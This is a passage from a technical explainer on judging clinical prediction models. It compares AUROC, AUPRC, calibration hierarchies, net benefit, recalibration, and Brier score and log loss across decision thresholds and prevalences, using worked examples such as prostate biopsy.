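*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* calls AUPRC essential for assessing clinical utility. Its models predict from tissue slides whether a breast cancer is positive for HER2, a protein that some drugs target. About 21% of the slides were positive. The models had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.41 to 0.45, which the paper describes as only a modest improvement on the baseline. Whether that improvement is useful depends on the threshold. The models also detected only 7% to 8% of positive cases at the default cut-off. AUPRC does not show this, because it depends only on the order of the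 scores. The paper also recommends reporting the PPV at the chosen cut-off, and that PPV can be compared with a threshold.

### How the two areas weight ranking errors

Many papers claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC for rare events, often with poor support. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.5 million papers using a language model and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. The paper most often cited wrongly was by Davis and Goadrich (2006), who argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve but do not say that the area under it is a better measure.

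McDermott and colleagues also derive how the two areas differ. Take each patient with the event in turn, set the cut-off at that patient's score, and calculate the false positive rate and the share of all patients flagged, s. Averaging over these patients gives:

- AUROC = 1 − average of FPR
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR/s)

Near the top of the ranking, s is small, so dividing by it gives false positives there more weight.

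Suppose the highest-scoring of the 1,000 patients in the running example does not have cancer and the second-highest does. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.005. Now suppose the 349th patient does not have cancer and the 350th is the 80th patient who does. Swapping them raises average precision by about 0.0000065, less than 1/700 as much. Both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount, 1/90,000.

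McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a mistake higher in the ranking always raises AUPRC more. This is slightly too strong. If only the 11th and 13th of the first 13 patients have cancer, moving the 13th up one place raises average precision more than moving the 11th up one place. Corrections higher in the ranking still clearly tend to raise AUPRC more, and this tendency does not depend on how rare the event is.

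They conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the model. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a specific use in mind, and for uses such as cancer screening, where missing a case is very harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the worse error and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing which molecules to test in expensive drug trials.

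Neither AUROC nor AUPRC weights ranking errors by how much they matter to a decision with a known threshold. Swapping two neighbouring patients in the ranking changes net benefit only if the cut-off falls between them. In cancer screening, the threshold is low, so the cut-off is far down the ranking, where AUPRC gives errors the least weight. AUROC is better in this respect, but it gives errors near the cut-off the same weight as all others.

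### Groups with different prevalences

Patients from a group with a higher prevalence tend to have higher scores, so correcting errors in that group tends to raise AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated in the lower-prevalence group and the prevalence in that group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two patients from the higher-prevalence group.

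They then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each step, they tried 15 random changes to the ranking and kept the best one. Choosing by AUROC improved the model in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the higher-prevalence group and made it worse in the other.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained models on four public data sets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Across the eight comparisons, AUPRC tended to favour the higher-prevalence group more as the difference in prevalence grew (rank correlation 0.905), but the effect was mild. A hospital that serves groups with different prevalences can check for this problem directly by calculating net benefit in each group.

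Richardson and colleagues welcomed McDermott and colleagues' analysis as further evidence that the common advice rests on a misunderstanding, but they still consider the precision-recall curve highly informative for comparing classifiers on the same data. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, still repeats the advice that the precision-recall curve is more informative when positives are scarce.

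### When only the top of the list matters

A better reason for that study to choose its models by average precision is that a screening tool flags only the highest-ranked patients. If a clinic can follow up only a few patients, how well the model ranks the rest makes no difference.

Flores and colleagues consider a clinic that can act on exactly K patients. Every extra true positive replaces a false positive, so the model with the highest precision among its top K patients also has the highest net benefit. For cases where K is uncertain, they list AUPRC and AUROC as possible measures, because both average over different numbers of flagged patients. AUPRC is the more natural choice if K is likely to be small.

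Even then, AUPRC includes cut-offs that the clinic could never use. If 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and only 50 biopsies are available, recall cannot exceed 50%, but AUPRC also averages precision over recall levels above 50%. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) addresses this by measuring the area only for scores above a chosen threshold.

Richardson and colleagues prefer the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, which does not change with prevalence. They suggest it for a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. But if almost all the antibodies are negative, a false positive rate of 10% means about 10,000 false positives, 100 times the number the researcher can test. Precision among the 100 highest-ranked antibodies would fit the decision better.

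### True negatives

Van Calster and colleagues object that precision and recall do not directly account for true negatives. This may not matter in some non-medical uses, but in medicine a true negative is a patient spared an unnecessary intervention.

Suppose that another 1,000 men without cancer join the running example and the model flags none of them. It still finds 80 cancers with 270 false positives, so recall and precision do not change. But biopsying everyone would now cause 1,900 unneeded biopsies instead of 900. The cancer rate among unflagged men falls from 3.1% to 1.2%, so at a threshold of 2.4% the model goes from worse than treat-all to better.

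Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern with real antibody data, where adding negatives with very low scores raised AUROC and left AUPRC unchanged. The objection applies less to the precision-recall plot itself, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the true negatives from a point on the plot. In the example, the prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, which lowers the precision needed to beat treat-all.

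## What calibration guarantees and what it does not

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, but a doctor who compares a patient's estimated risk with a treatment threshold relies on the number itself. If a model is well enough calibrated, acting on its predictions is on average no worse than treating everyone or treating no one, though it may be no better than either.

### Four levels of calibration

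Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

- **Mean calibration:** the average predicted risk equals the event rate.
- **Weak calibration:** the predictions are also neither too extreme nor too close to the average.
- **Moderate calibration:** among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk. This is what people usually mean by "calibrated".
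- **Strong calibration:** the event rate equals the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values, such as every combination of age and PSA level.

To check weak calibration, researchers fit a logistic model to patients whose outcomes they know:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is b. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, which often happens when developers fit a model to too few patients. In one simulation by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, a model with the correct formula had a slope of 0.80 in new patients when it was developed on 100 patients, and 1.00 when it was developed on 10,000. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and a negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average. A weakly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope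 of 1.

A weakly calibrated model can still be worse than a trivial classifier. Suppose a model divides patients into three equal groups with predicted risks of 10%, 25% and 50%, and the event rates are 15%, 15% and 55%. The calibration intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1 because the three errors cancel out. But a doctor with a treatment threshold of 12% would leave the first group untreated. Treating everyone would be better, because that group's event rate of 15% is above the threshold.

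Strong calibration requires a model that captures exactly how every predictor affects risk. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues consider this attainable only in "utopia" and recommend aiming for moderate calibration.

### Why a moderately calibrated model does no harm

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues proved that, at every threshold, a moderately calibrated model has an expected net benefit no lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. Hoessly gives a shorter proof, which uses the event rates among flagged and unflagged patients.

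A doctor with threshold t flags every patient whose predicted risk is at least t. Suppose that the flagged patients have predicted risks r₁, …, rₖ, and that a share wⱼ of all patients has risk rⱼ. Moderate calibration means that the expected event rate in each of these groups is rⱼ, so the expected event rate among all flagged patients is:

PPV = (w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ)/(w₁ + … + wₖ) ≥ t

The inequality holds because an average of numbers that are all at least t is also at least t. The model is therefore no worse than treating no one. By the same reasoning, the event rate among unflagged patients is below t, so the model is no worse than treating everyone. If the model flags everyone, it is identical to treat-all, so by the inequality the prevalence is at least t and treat-all is at least as good as treat-none. If the model flags no one, it is identical to treat-none, so the prevalence is below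 t and treat-none is at least as good as treat-all.

Calibration also guarantees that the event rate in a group with predicted risk r is r, so acting exactly when r is at least t does at least as well as any other rule based only on the predictions, including treating everyone or no one. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this stronger guarantee "no regrets". It adds a second, "no surprises", which means that the average loss a doctor would calculate from the predictions equals the average loss that occurs.

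These guarantees hold in expectation, so a calibrated model can still perform worse than a trivial classifier in a particular sample by chance. Hoessly also points out that researchers can rarely confirm moderate calibration. A model with continuous predictors may give every patient a different predicted risk, which leaves no group in which to measure an event rate.

Moderate calibration is sufficient to avoid harm, but it isn't necessary. In an example from Hoessly, half of the patients have a predicted risk of 80% and an event rate of 90%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 20% and an event rate of 10%. Both predicted risks are wrong, but the model is never worse than treating everyone or treating no one. At thresholds between 20% and 80%, it treats only the half with the 90% event rate. At other thresholds, it treats everyone or no one, whichever is better.

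The errors can still reduce net benefit. At a threshold of 85%, the model flags no one, while treating the high-risk half would have a net benefit of 0.167. According to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), only a calibrated model rules out such losses in every possible decision.

A model can avoid harm at every threshold without being perfectly calibrated. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) gives a formula for "V-calibration error", which compares acting on the predictions with the better of treating everyone and treating no one, at the threshold where the predictions compare worst. The error is zero exactly when, for every threshold, the event rate is at most the threshold among patients with predictions below it and at least the threshold among patients with predictions above it.

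### Calibrated but useless

Suppose a model gives all 1,000 patients in the running example a risk of 10%. Exactly 10% of them have cancer, so the model is moderately calibrated. A doctor using the model would biopsy everyone if their threshold was below 10% and no one if it was above 10%. The model reproduces a trivial classifier at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5.

A calibrated model that does separate patients may also add little. Suppose another model gives 500 patients a risk of 8%, and 40 of them have cancer, and gives another 500 a risk of 12%, and 60 of them have cancer. Its AUROC is 0.556. It flags everyone at thresholds below 8% and no one at thresholds above 12%, so it adds value only between the two. At 10%, where its relative utility is highest, its net benefit is only 0.011, or one extra true positive for every 90 patients assessed.

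The spread of a calibrated model's predictions therefore limits how useful the model can be. If all the predicted risks are on the same side of a doctor's threshold, the model cannot change any decision.

### How miscalibration does harm

Suppose the two-group model gives risks of 18% and 27% instead of the correct 8% and 12%. A doctor with a threshold of 15% would biopsy everyone, for a net benefit of −0.059. With the correct risks, the same doctor would biopsy no one, for a net benefit of 0. The order of the patients has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.556.

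The table compares these versions with a third, which halves the correct risks to 4% and 6%:

| Threshold | Better trivial classifier | Correct risks (8%, 12%) | Too high (18%, 27%) | Too low (4%, 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| 7% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

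The version with risks that are too high does harm only at thresholds above the prevalence, and the version with risks that are too low does harm only at thresholds below it. This holds for any model that errs in the same direction in every group. If a model overestimates every risk, the patients it leaves unflagged have predicted risks below t and even lower event rates, so it cannot be worse than treating everyone. It can be worse than treating no one, because it can flag groups whose event rates are below t. But when t is below the prevalence, treating everyone is better than treating no one, so the model is at least as good as either. The same argument in reverse applies to a model that underestimates every risk.

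Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, found this pattern in simulations of 500,000 patients each. They started with perfectly calibrated models, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998 and event rates of 1%, 20% or 70%, and then distorted the intercept or the slope. The table shows where each type of miscalibration could make a model worse than a trivial classifier:

| Type of miscalibration | Below the event rate | Above the event rate |
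|---|---|---|
| Risks too high | No harm | Worse than treat-none |
| Risks too low | Worse than treat-all | No harm |
| Risks too extreme (slope below 1) | Worse than treat-all | Worse than treat-none |
| Risks too close to average (slope above 1) | No harm | No harm |

Harm occurred over only part of each range. Miscalibration had less effect when the model discriminated better or the threshold was close to the event rate. This helps explain how ADNEX could underestimate risk and still beat both rules.

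Predictions that are too close to the average reduce net benefit, but they don't make the model worse than treating everyone or no one. This is because the few patients the model flags at a high threshold have even higher event rates than predicted, and the few it leaves unflagged at a low threshold have even lower ones.

Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example of predictions that were too extreme. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes, which does no good if the nodes contain only benign tissue. A model to identify benign tissue, fitted to 150 Norwegian patients, had a calibration slope of 0.53 in 315 patients from Indiana. Its AUROC there was fairly good, at 0.77, but at thresholds up to 15% it was worse than classifying everyone as benign, and between 65% and 90% it was worse than classifying no one as benign.

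### Which errors matter for one decision

A wrong prediction changes a decision only if the prediction and the true event rate are on opposite sides of the threshold. A doctor with a threshold of 10% makes the same decision whether a patient's predicted risk is 20% or 90%. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* therefore finds that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration near the threshold.

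Summary measures of calibration, such as the expected calibration error (ECE), do not depend on the threshold. The ECE is the average absolute difference between predicted risks and event rates. Suppose the model in the running example gives all 350 flagged patients a risk of 90% and all 650 unflagged patients a risk of 0%. The event rates in these groups are 22.9% and 3.1%, so the ECE is about 25 percentage points. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is still 0.050, because each group's predicted risk is on the same side of the threshold as its event rate.

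A model with a much smaller ECE can still do harm. In a clinic with a prevalence of 2%, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.5% has an ECE of only 1.5 percentage points. A doctor who used this model with a treatment threshold of 1% would treat no one. Treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.010, about half of what perfect prediction could achieve.

ECE does limit how much net benefit is lost by trusting the predictions. If a group has predicted risk p and event rate q, the doctor makes the wrong choice only if t lies between them. The loss is then proportional to the distance between q and t, which cannot exceed the distance between q and p. Averaged over all groups, the loss is at most ECE/(1 − t). *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes ECE as only a loose upper bound on the loss. In the running example the bound is 0.28, while the actual loss is zero.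 In the low-prevalence clinic the bound is 0.015, which is three quarters of the highest possible net benefit of 0.02.

Some researchers therefore measure calibration by its effect on decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) distinguishes the loss in one fixed decision from the largest loss in any decision. The first is enough for a hospital that will use a model for a single purpose, but a developer who does not know how others will use the model has to consider the second. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes "Cutoff Calibration Error", which limits the loss when users choose only among rules that treat patients whose predicted risk is above some cut-off. The paper also shows that a model's distance to the nearest calibrated model can be arbitrarily small while decisions based on the model are far from the best possible.

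At a single threshold t, comparing PPV and 1 − NPV with t is enough to show whether a model beats both trivial classifiers. To get the most from the model's ranking, the hospital also needs its predictions to be accurate at t. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, prove that when event rates rise with predicted risk, a model already has the highest net benefit that recalibration can achieve if and only if patients with a predicted risk of t have an event rate of t.

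### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration corrects a model's predictions but keeps the model itself. The simplest method adjusts only the intercept, adding the same amount to the log odds of every prediction so that the average prediction matches the observed event rate. For the two-group model with predicted risks of 18% and 27%, this multiplies the odds by about 0.38 and gives risks of 7.7% and 12.3%. The doctor with a threshold of 15% would now correctly biopsy no one. A little harm remains at thresholds between 7.7% and 8% and between 12% and 12.3%, where one group's predicted and true risks are still on opposite sides of the threshold.

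Logistic recalibration also adjusts the slope:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

With a = −1.13 and b = 0.86, the two-group model's predictions return to 8% and 12%. The correction is exact because there are two groups and two parameters to adjust. In the three-group example, where the predicted risks were 10%, 25% and 50%, the intercept is already 0 and the slope is already 1, so logistic recalibration would change nothing and the model would still be worse than treating everyone at a threshold of 12%.

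Researchers can correct such a model by fitting a flexible calibration curve or re-estimating the effects of the predictors. After Van Calster and Vickers applied a flexible curve to the testicular cancer model, it was no longer worse than treating everyone or treating no one. But they measured net benefit in the same patients they used to fit the curve, so the result is probably optimistic.

Another approach is to recalibrate the model for a particular decision threshold. Mishra and colleagues simulated a model that underestimates risks near a threshold of 30% and overestimates them elsewhere. With data on 5,000 patients, standard logistic recalibration raised its standardised net benefit from 0.430 to 0.455. Two modified versions of the method raised it to about 0.50. One gives more weight to patients with risks near the threshold, and the other considers only corrections whose estimated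 net benefit is close to the best achievable. With 500 patients, the first had no advantage over the standard method and the second gained only 0.012. Both can make predictions less accurate away from the threshold, which is a problem if other doctors use the model with different thresholds.

Recalibration needs enough data from the setting where the hospital will use the model. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to assess the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible curve. At a prevalence of 10%, observing 200 events requires about 2,000 patients.

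Recalibration cannot separate patients with the same predicted risk, however much data is available. Even after perfect recalibration, the two-group model has an AUROC of 0.556 and is useful only at thresholds between 8% and 12%. A hospital whose threshold is 15% would need a model with better predictors. Mishra and colleagues also advise looking for the cause of miscalibration before correcting it, since the hospital may be able to fix the cause directly, as with inconsistent measurement.

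### Choosing a more cautious cut-off

A hospital may suspect that a model is miscalibrated but lack the data to correct it. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) considers a user who knows only that the calibration error is at most α. It looks for the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the net benefit lost compared with the best cut-off in hindsight.

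Suppose α is 10 percentage points, the decision threshold is 8%, and a group of patients has a predicted risk of 7%. Their true event rate could be anything from 0% to 17%. If the doctor treats them and the rate is 0%, the loss is proportional to 8 − 0 = 8. If the doctor does not treat them and the rate is 17%, the loss is proportional to 17 − 8 = 9. Treating them is the more cautious choice, even though their predicted risk is below the threshold. The two worst-case losses are equal at a predicted risk of 6%, so that is the cautious cut-off.

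When α is a limit on the error at every predicted risk, the cut-offs for low and moderate thresholds are:

- **t below α/2:** treat everyone.
- **t between α/2 and α:** use 2t − α.
- **t between α and 1 − α:** use t.

For thresholds near 100%, the pattern reverses and the cut-offs are above t. The cut-off moves only near the ends of the scale, because a risk cannot be below 0% or above 100%. In the middle, the model could be wrong by equal amounts in either direction, so for a biopsy threshold of 10%, a possible error of five points is no reason to change the cut-off.

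If α limits only the average error, some predictions may be off by much more than α, so the cautious cut-off is more extreme. With a threshold of 8% and an average error of up to 10 percentage points, the cut-off falls to the lowest risk on the model's scale.

Rothblum and Yona tested the method on trial data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained models on small samples, the cautious cut-offs increased average net benefit. With more training data, assuming a large error greatly reduced it. They averaged over thresholds from 0% to 100%, a much wider range than any one medical decision involves, so we can infer little about the gain at a particular threshold. Someone also has to choose α, and a hospital with enough local data to estimate it well could often recalibrate the model instead.

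Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that the ordinary threshold gives the best worst-case result even when the forecasts satisfy only "decision calibration", a weaker property than full calibration. For a yes-or-no treatment, decision calibration means that the average predicted risk equals the event rate both among flagged patients and among unflagged patients.

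### Harm within subgroups

A model that is calibrated overall can be worse than a trivial classifier in every subgroup. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men and 50 women and a threshold of 50%:

| | Predicted risk 80% | Predicted risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 patients, event rate 40% | 40 patients, event rate 10% |
| Women | 40 patients, event rate 90% | 10 patients, event rate 60% |
| All | 50 patients, event rate 80% | 50 patients, event rate 20% |

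The model is moderately calibrated and has a net benefit of 0.30 overall, against 0 for treating everyone or no one. But only 40% of the men it flags have the event, so treating no men would be better. Treating all women would also be better, because 60% of the women it leaves unflagged have the event. A doctor who ignored the model and treated all women and no men would achieve a net benefit of 0.34.

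The no-harm proof still holds here, but only for the population in which the model is calibrated. Strong calibration would prevent the problem if sex were one of the predictors. If the model did not use sex, event rates could differ between men and women with the same predicted risk, even if the model were strongly calibrated.

Rothblum and Yona found harm of this kind in the brain-injury data. Their model was well calibrated overall but much less so in patients who had been deprived of oxygen, a predictor the model left out. In these patients, it was worse than a trivial classifier at some thresholds. A cautious cut-off that allowed for an average error of 20 points largely removed the harm. Mishra and colleagues report that a cardiovascular risk score predicted an average risk of 12.5% for Black men in one American study, but only 7.1% had an event.

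Multicalibration methods try to limit calibration error in many subgroups at once. If a model is moderately calibrated within a subgroup, the no-harm proof applies to that subgroup too. Checking calibration in each subgroup takes far more data, because each would need the recommended 200 patients with the event and 200 without it.

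## Judging a model when the threshold or prevalence is uncertain

Whether a model is worth using depends on the decision threshold and the prevalence. The researchers who develop or validate it often don't know either value for the clinics that will use it. They can report results for many values or average over the plausible ones. An average makes it easy to choose between models, but in a particular clinic the model with the best average can be worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

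### Why thresholds differ

Thresholds vary with patients' ages and preferences, as in the prostate biopsy examples. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) suggests that the threshold for aggressive cancer surgery might be a 10% risk of progression for younger patients and 20% for older ones. At a predicted risk of 15%, only the younger patients would have the operation. The threshold for a biopsy can also vary because some patients are more likely than others to get an infection from it.

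Experts disagree about thresholds too. Flores and colleagues list three for offering women tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, at risks of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The highest threshold implies a harm-to-benefit ratio almost twice that of the lowest.

### Moving a model to a clinic with fewer cases

Prevalence in the validation data can differ from prevalence in the clinic because of local referral or screening policies. Some developers also deliberately train models on data with a higher prevalence than any clinic would see.

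Suppose the running example's model moves to the clinic described earlier, where prevalence is 2%, and its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. The slope m is then 5.4 times as large at every threshold, and the useful interval falls from 3.1%–22.9% to 0.6%–5.2%.

| Threshold | m at 10% prevalence | m at 2% prevalence | Useful at 10%? | Useful at 2%? | Prevalences at which the model is useful |
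|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 1 | No | Yes | 0.8% to 6.7% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 2.58 | Yes | Barely | 1.9% to 15.6% |
| 10% | 1 | 5.44 | Yes | No | 4.0% to 28.0% |
| 20% | 2.25 | 12.25 | Yes | No | 8.6% to 46.7% |

At a 5% threshold, the gain in the new clinic is only one true positive per 1,900 patients assessed. For this reason, *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, recommends that testing policies account for each setting's disease and population.

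The predicted risks also need correcting. If the model still gives flagged patients a risk of 22.9%, a doctor with a threshold of 10% will biopsy them, although only 5.2% have cancer, and the net benefit will be −0.017. Multiplying the odds of each prediction by (2/98)/(10/90), or 0.18, lowers the risks to 5.2% for flagged patients and 0.6% for the rest, and the doctor correctly biopsies no one.

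This assumes that the two rates stay fixed, an assumption that Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, call "label shift". The assumption is plausible when a disease causes the findings that the model uses and only the share of patients with the disease changes. It is less plausible when the predictors are risk factors for a later event. A clinic may have fewer events because it has fewer high-risk patients, while patients with the same risk factors have the same event rate as before.

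If the running example's two groups keep their event rates of 22.9% and 3.1%, but the high-risk group shrinks from 35% to 9.7% of patients, prevalence falls to 5%, sensitivity to 44% and the false positive rate to 8%. The useful interval does not change, and correcting the predictions for the lower prevalence would make them wrong.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the mix of patients (the spectrum effect). *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose. In the running example, a change of this size would raise the PPV at 2% prevalence from 5.2% to at most 5.9%.

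Differences between groups of patients can be much larger. The same paper describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. If m were 5.44, using the test would be better than treating no one in the first group but not in the second.

### Brier score and log loss as average regret

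A researcher who does not know the threshold could average a model's performance over all thresholds. Two common measures of prediction error do this, and both can be written in terms of regret, which here means the expected loss of utility per patient compared with perfect prediction. With benefit and harm scaled so that B + H = 1, a missed event loses 1 − t and an unneeded treatment loses t. Regret at threshold t, written R(t), is then half the height of the Brier curve described earlier. Rothblum and Yona define regret differently, by comparing a cut-off with the best available one.

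The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for patients with the event and 0 for the others). To see why, suppose a patient without the event has a predicted risk of s. Every doctor with a threshold below s treats this patient, at a cost of t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the cost is s²/2. A patient with the event goes untreated by every doctor with a threshold above s, at a cost of 1 − t, which averages (1 − s)²/2. Each is half the squared error, so:

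Brier score = 2 × average of R(t) over all thresholds from 0 to 1

Zhu and colleagues state the result in this form. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from their main theorem, although their proof contains it. The factor does not change how models rank.

Log loss is the average of −ln(s) for patients with the event and −ln(1 − s) for patients without it. It is also a sum of regret over thresholds, but with weights of 1/[t(1 − t)]. A threshold of 1% has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, so log loss depends much more on decisions in which one error is far worse than the other.

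If the running example's model predicts 22.9% for flagged patients and 3.1% for the others, its Brier score is 0.081. Predicting 10% for everyone scores 0.090. Doctors who use that single prediction each choose the better of treating everyone and treating no one, so the model reduces average regret by 10% compared with having no model. All of the reduction comes from thresholds inside the model's useful interval.

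### A counterexample

Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score does not measure clinical utility. Their example, which Flores and colleagues later reproduced, compares two tests in a population with a prevalence of 20%. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and the other has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. For the Brier score, a positive result counts as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative result as 0%.

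| Policy | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly specific test | 0.725 | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Highly sensitive test | 0.725 | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Treat all | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat none | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specific test has the best Brier score of the policies compared, and the sensitive test has a worse score than treating no one. The sensitive test has the highest net benefit at thresholds of 5% and 10% and ties for the highest at 20%. The specific test has a lower net benefit than treating everyone at 5% and 10%. Both tests have the same AUROC.

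The example also includes models with continuous predictions. One that severely underestimates risk has a Brier score of 0.18, much better than the sensitive test's 0.41, but its net benefit at a 5% threshold is only 0.09.

Part of the sensitive test's poor score comes from treating a positive result as certain disease. Using each test's event rates as predictions instead gives Brier scores of 0.117 for the specific test and 0.139 for the sensitive one. The gap is much smaller, but the specific test still scores better.

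The ranking of the two tests depends on how the thresholds are weighted. The sensitive test has lower regret at thresholds below 20%, and the specific test has lower regret above 20%. An even average over all thresholds favours the specific test because 80% of its weight is above 20%. That weight is irrelevant to doctors whose thresholds are between 5% and 20%.

### Averaging over plausible thresholds only

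Flores and colleagues accept the counterexample but reply that the fault lies in averaging over implausible thresholds. Their alternative is to average regret over a range from a to b that doctors consider reasonable, which takes four steps:

- Raise every predicted risk below a to a, and lower every predicted risk above b to b. This changes no decision for thresholds inside the range.
- Calculate the Brier score of these predictions.
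- Treat the outcomes in the same way, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b, and calculate the Brier score that they would have as predictions.
- Subtract the second score from the first and divide by b − a.

The result is twice the average regret over the range. They derive a similar version of log loss.

Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test in the counterexample scores 0.12, the specific test 0.18, treating everyone 0.20 and treating no one 0.35, so the sensitive test now correctly ranks first. In the running example, the model reduces average regret by 35% over this range, up from 10% over all thresholds, compared with using the better trivial classifier at each threshold.

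The reproduction is flawed because its "well calibrated" model has a worse Brier score than a version that underestimates risk. This is impossible if the first model is truly calibrated and both rank patients in the same order. The flaw does not affect the results for the two yes-or-no tests, which are enough to support the reply.

In a second example, Flores and colleagues compare models that predict breast cancer, using risk thresholds for tamoxifen from 1.66% to 3%. They adjusted one machine-learning model to focus on a risk of 2%. Its overall Brier score was much worse than that of the best alternatives (0.0415 against 0.0263), and its AUROC was lower than that of a standard logistic model (0.591 against 0.606). But over the tamoxifen thresholds, it had the best (lowest) score, 0.00055 against 0.00066 for each of the other three models.

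The comparison leaves out the trivial classifiers. These scores are evidently not divided by b − a, and without that division treating everyone would score at most 0.00062 at any prevalence. The three other models were therefore worse, on average over the relevant thresholds, than giving every woman tamoxifen.

Zhu and colleagues propose weighting thresholds by a smooth distribution, as Hand does in the H-measure, instead of using a range with sharp limits. Two of their examples, Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15), both peak at a threshold of 12.5%. The first suits a population with varied thresholds, or researchers who are unsure of the threshold, and the second suits a more uniform population. Flores and colleagues object that doctors cannot easily say how spread out such a distribution should be. The spread matters in this example because Beta(2,8) puts 44% of its weight on thresholds above 20%,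 while Beta(3,15) puts 31% there. A range is easier to discuss with doctors, but it fully counts a threshold just inside the limit and ignores one just outside it.

### Averaging over prevalences

A developer may know the ratio of harm to benefit but not the prevalence in the clinics that will use the model. Flores, Smith and colleagues fix the ratio and average net benefit over a range of prevalences. For each prevalence, they reweight the validation patients to match it, correct the odds of every prediction as in the 2% clinic above, and apply the decision threshold. Their form of net benefit also credits true negatives, which adds the same amount to every policy's net benefit at a given prevalence.

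The average gives equal weight to equal intervals of log odds, because the prevalence of a condition can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more. For prevalences from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half of the weight below 1 in 1,000. Averaging evenly over prevalence itself would put only 9% there.

Raising the prevalence multiplies the odds of every corrected prediction by the same factor, so each patient's prediction crosses the threshold at one particular prevalence. The average over prevalences therefore reduces to a version of log loss with its scores limited to a range, and calculating it does not require a separate analysis at each prevalence.

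Suppose the threshold is 10% and the running example's model might be used in clinics with prevalences from 2% to 20%. If its true and false positive rates stay fixed and its predictions are corrected for each clinic's prevalence, its average net benefit is 0.037, compared with 0.016 for the better of treating everyone and treating no one at each prevalence. But prevalences below 4% make up 28% of the range on the log-odds scale. In clinics with those prevalences, the corrected model flags no one, so it is no better than treating no one, and the uncorrected model would do harm.

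Flores, Smith and colleagues also use the method to compare groups of patients. In a public sample of hospital data, a score for predicting death had a higher AUROC in African American patients than in Caucasian patients, but was badly miscalibrated for African American patients. The method expresses both effects in the same units, so a researcher can compare their sizes. African American patients made up only about 10% of the sample, too few for firm conclusions about the score itself.

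### Two ways to summarise the whole range

Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, also fix the ratio of harm to benefit and vary the prevalence, but they count only whether a model is useful and not by how much. For each cut-off, the lowest and highest prevalences at which the model beats both trivial classifiers are:

- Lowest = FPR × H/(FPR × H + TPR × B)
- Highest = (1 − FPR) × H/[(1 − FPR) × H + (1 − TPR) × B]

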